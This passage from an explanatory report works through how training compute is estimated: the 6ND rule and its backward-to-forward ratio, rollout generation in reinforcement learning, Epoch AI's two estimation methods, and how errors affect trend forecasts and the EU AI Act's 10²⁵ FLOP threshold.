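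Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, use the same proportion. In most of their experiments on a single chip, the model generates 64 rollouts per prompt and trains on 16, chosen to make the scores vary as much as possible. Their method reached standard GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. They discard rollouts to save time and memory, because chips can generate many rollouts in parallel but training on them quickly fills the memory. A discarded rollout therefore adds little time, but generating it still takes 2N FLOPs per token.

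The share of compute used for generation varies widely between runs. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) trains on all rollouts in its standard GRPO runs, and generation accounts for about a quarter of the FLOP. With 64 rollouts per prompt, generation uses 0.68 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and training uses 2.10 × 10¹⁸.

At the other extreme, *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains an 8.19-billion-parameter model as an agent that handles simulated retail customers over many turns. The run processed 2.49 billion tokens during generation and trained on only 108 million. By the formula, generation took 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and training 0.5 × 10¹⁹, so generation accounts for 89% of the total. Counting only the training passes would underestimate the total by a factor of almost nine.

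Discarded rollouts explain only part of this. The run drops a group when all 16 of its rollouts get the same score, because comparing them then teaches the model nothing. But 8 to 20 of the 20 groups in each batch remain, so discarding should account for a factor of about 2.5 at most. The rest is probably because the generation count includes the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, and an agent may process the conversation so far again at every turn.

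*Divergent Paths* also uses 6N for training, although it trains LoRA adapters, for which 4N would be closer. Correcting this lowers the total by only 4% because the training passes are a small part of it.

The following table gives the required or executed work for each case. N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training passes, so the last row includes the compute used to generate rollouts that the model did not train on. Only the second row includes the attention term.

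| Case | Backward-to-forward ratio | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining or full fine-tuning | 2:1 | 6ND |
| The same, with a context of eight times the width | 2:1 | 12ND |
| Full activation recomputation (executed) | 3:1 | 8ND |
| Frozen weights with small adapters throughout | about 1:1 | about 4ND |
| Reinforcement learning, all rollouts used | 1:1 | 8ND |
| The same, with a reference model | 0.67:1 | 10ND |
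| Reinforcement learning, one rollout in four used, no reference model | 0.4:1 | 14ND |

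## Estimating, forecasting and regulating training compute

A developer can check its logs for how many tokens a training run processed and how many rollouts were discarded. Outsiders have to estimate the compute from what the developer publishes, and many of their estimates use the factor of three.

### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute describes two methods, both adapted from OpenAI's 2018 analysis. The first counts operations:

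training FLOP = forward FLOP per example × 3 × examples × epochs,

where an epoch is one pass through the dataset. For transformer language models, this comes to 6ND.

The second method multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilization, so it does not use the backward-to-forward ratio. For example, OpenAI trained iGPT-L, one version of its image model Image GPT, for about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Assuming 30% utilization, Epoch AI estimates that the training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

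Epoch AI prefers the first method when there is enough information, because utilization is hard to estimate. When it applied both methods to a few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Sevilla co-wrote, compared 23 pairs of estimates. The average difference was a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs probably differed by much more.

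Like OpenAI's own comparison, these are weak tests of the ratio, because a true ratio of 3:1 would make the operation count only 25% too low. The methods are also less independent than they look. Erben and colleagues define utilization as the tokens per second that a run achieves, divided by the most that the chips could process given the model's architecture. Calculating that maximum requires the FLOP per token, which is usually taken to be 6N. If a developer reports utilization calculated this way, multiplying it by chip time and peak speed gives 6ND again, so the cross-check can expose a misread token count but not an error in the factor of 6.

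Mistakes in the forward count can be far larger than any error in the ratio. One worked example in Epoch AI's guide is a network that reads sequences of 400 × 400 images and starts with a convolution of 16 small filters. The convolution takes 160 million FLOP per image by the formula in the guide's table of layers. The example instead squares the image's height and width and leaves out the filter size, which gives about 1 trillion FLOP, or 6,400 times too much. The rest of the network takes only 1.3 billion FLOP per image, so the example's total of 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is about 700 times too high. The same wrong formula appears in *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of AI models. It is unclear whether any entry in the database relied on it.

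The database gives each entry a confidence level. The highest, "Confident", means Epoch AI is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative", which is the level given to GPT-4. When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI can infer the compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. This calculation doesn't use the backward-forward ratio directly, but any errors in the compute figures used to fit the curve will affect the result.

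Two appendices of the guide still use a different multiplier. The formulas for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, multiply the forward FLOP by 3.5, and the appendix on dropout gives a ratio of 2.5:1. Both produce estimates 17% higher than the main text's factor of 3. The dropout appendix refers to 2.5 as if it had already been introduced, so it is most likely left over from an earlier draft. The algebra gives no reason to treat recurrent networks differently, and Epoch AI's own worked example, which includes a recurrent layer, multiplies by 3.

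### What an error does to a trend

If a forecaster estimates a run at 6ND and the true ratio is 3:1, the run took 8ND, a third more than the estimate. With a ratio of 1:1, it took 4ND, a third less.

Forecasters mostly use such estimates to follow growth over time. Erben and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data, put the growth in training compute for notable models at four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024. At that speed, an error of a given size corresponds to a certain number of months of growth:

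| Source of error | Size (factor) | Months at 5× a year | Months at 4× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier of 3.5 instead of 3 | 1.17 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| True ratio of 3:1 | 1.33 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| True ratio of 1:1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Largest gap between Epoch AI's two methods | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Edge of the "Confident" band | 3 | 8.2 | 9.5 |

Even if the ratio were wrong for every model, a forecast of when training runs will reach a given level of compute would be off by about three months. If training compute grows more slowly, the same error would shift the forecast by more.

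A constant error shifts the whole trend, and the slope changes only if the error changes over time. The switch from image classifiers to language models caused a drift in the error that is too small to see in a trend that quadruples every year. The factor of three overstates training compute by about 3% for a network like Network-in-Network, but not for a transformer.

Reinforcement learning could cause a larger drift. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 went to training after pretraining. They say they would not have expected this a year earlier.

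Suppose that total training compute grows 4.5 times a year and that reinforcement learning's share of it rises from nothing to half within two years. A forecaster who counts reinforcement learning at 6N FLOP per token instead of 8N would measure growth of 4.2 times a year, and one who leaves it out would measure only 3.2 times. After the share stops rising, both would measure 4.5 times again, but their totals would stay too low.

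Leaving out reinforcement learning compute is therefore the bigger danger, and it could easily happen with Epoch AI's database. The database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, and its documentation lists a distinct phase of training that starts from a pretrained model as one sign of fine-tuning. The documentation does not mention reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning usually fits that description, so anyone who plots a trend from the database should check which column includes its compute.

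### From training to running a model

The factor of three also helps estimate how much work a trained model could do. Because running a model takes 2N FLOP per token and training it takes 6N, the chips that trained it on D tokens could process 3D tokens in the same time, provided they reach the same utilization. If the backward-to-forward ratio is r instead of 2, they could process (1 + r) × D tokens.

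Using the 6ND formula, Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That implies 15.6 trillion training tokens. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At an assumed utilization of 40%, training would take 67 days. In another 67 days, the same chips could run the trained model on 47 trillion tokens, or about 8 million per second. If one copy of the model generates 50 tokens per second, that is enough for about 160,000 copies at once.

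Utilization is the weak point of this estimate. To generate text, a chip must read the model's weights from memory again for every new token, and it often sits idle while it does so. Serving many users together lets one read produce a token for each of them, but if utilization fell from 40% to 4%, the cluster could run only 16,000 copies. A ratio of 3:1 instead of 2:1 would change the estimate by only a third. It would not affect a forecast that starts from the number of chips and their utilization when generating text, because that calculation uses only the forward pass's 2N FLOP per token.

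By the same arithmetic, inference (running a trained model) has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it did in training. Epoch AI's guide cites an estimate that inference makes up 70% to 90% of total compute. A model with that split would process between 7 and 27 times as many tokens in use as in training.

### The European Union's thresholds

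Whether a company has extra legal duties can depend on an estimate of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, among other things. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. They also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose.

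According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

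The European Commission accepts either of the two usual methods. For "some dense large language models" it allows the approximation 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters. A footnote defines "large" as having many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This looks like a mistake, because "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which the Commission cites, compares the context with the model's width, not its parameter count. As written, the footnote excludes practically nothing, since even with a context of a million tokens, a model with well over 83,000 parameters would pass. Under the paper's condition, a model with a width of 8,192 would fail at a context of 131,000 tokens, because one-twelfth of that is about 10,900.

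The restriction to dense models matters more. For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, which puts Qwen3-235B-A22B at about half the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Counting all its parameters would put it at five times the threshold.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a type of model with one-bit weights. They get this number by dividing 6 by BitNet's energy savings. But using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations, and the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision.

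#### The 30% margin

A developer may use any method, as long as it judges its estimate to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 6ND would be within that margin if the true total were between 4.2ND and 7.8ND, which corresponds to a backward-to-forward ratio between 1.1:1 and 2.9:1. The extremes that Hobbhahn and Sevilla found, 1:1 and 3:1, fall just outside this range.

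| Reported | What the guidelines count | Error as a share of the reported figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6ND for Llama 3.1 405B | 6ND plus attention | 7% |
| 8ND, including full activation recomputation | 6ND | 25% |
| 6ND for a run with a ratio of 1:1 | 4ND | 33% |
| 6ND for a run with a ratio of 3:1 | 8ND | 33% |
| 6ND for training on one private synthetic sample in ten | 26ND | 333% |

The first row comes from Erben and colleagues, whose detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B is 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used contexts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and 131,000 for only about 5% of it. Under the version of the attention term in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", attention alone would exceed the margin for a model with a width of 8,192 trained entirely on contexts of more than about 29,500 tokens.

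The second row arises because the Commission excludes recomputation, while a developer that measures the operations its chips execute would include it. Even with full recomputation, the estimate stays within the margin, though the discrepancy uses up most of it.

The two 33% errors are unlikely for a whole model. Pretraining batches are far too large to produce a 3:1 ratio, unless one counts recomputation. The 1:1 ratio does occur when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model with adapters, but the guidelines have a separate rule for this case, under which the company becomes the legal provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. With ordinary fine-tuning, this happens once the company trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. With adapters, which take about 4N FLOP per token, it happens once the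 company trains on more than half as many tokens as the original developer.

The chip-time method is also unreliable near a threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips. At an assumed utilization of 50%, its training compute comes to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the lower threshold, but at 40% it would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, just below.

#### Which forward passes count

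The last row of the table follows from the Commission's treatment of synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. If the data are not public, the developer must count the forward passes that generated them, including those for data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the same model generates the samples and is trained on them, and all samples are the same length, generation takes 200 units of compute (100 samples × 2 units) and training takes 60 (10 samples × 6 units). The usual formula would include only the 60 units for training, out of a total of 260.

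Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They argue that such data resemble human-written text, that auditors could hardly tell which model produced them, and that generating data should not give a company a higher compute total than acquiring them. The Commission's position has a firmer legal basis, because the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. But a developer could lower its total by publishing the data it generated, because the Commission exempts public synthetic data on the grounds that they may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

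The two positions are closer for reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues do count the compute used to generate data that depend on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained to play Go using games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on it took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Applying the factor of three to the training passes alone would therefore capture only 0.2% of the total.

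Large language models are far from that. If post-training takes 20% of the compute, as estimated for DeepSeek-R1, a developer that leaves it out reports 80 units instead of 100. The error is 25% of the reported figure, which is still within the margin. It would exceed the margin if post-training took more than 23% of the total.

#### Where the threshold should be

An error of a third matters only for models close to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If the true backward-to-forward ratio could be anywhere from 1:1 to 3:1, only estimates between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could fall on the wrong side of it. The training compute of the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so it passes through that range in five or six months.

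The dispute over the threshold itself involves a much larger factor of 10, or 17 to 20 months of growth. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the lower threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. As Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), experts and EU governments had also urged an update by April 2026, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act that summer, but the changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, do not affect the compute threshold.
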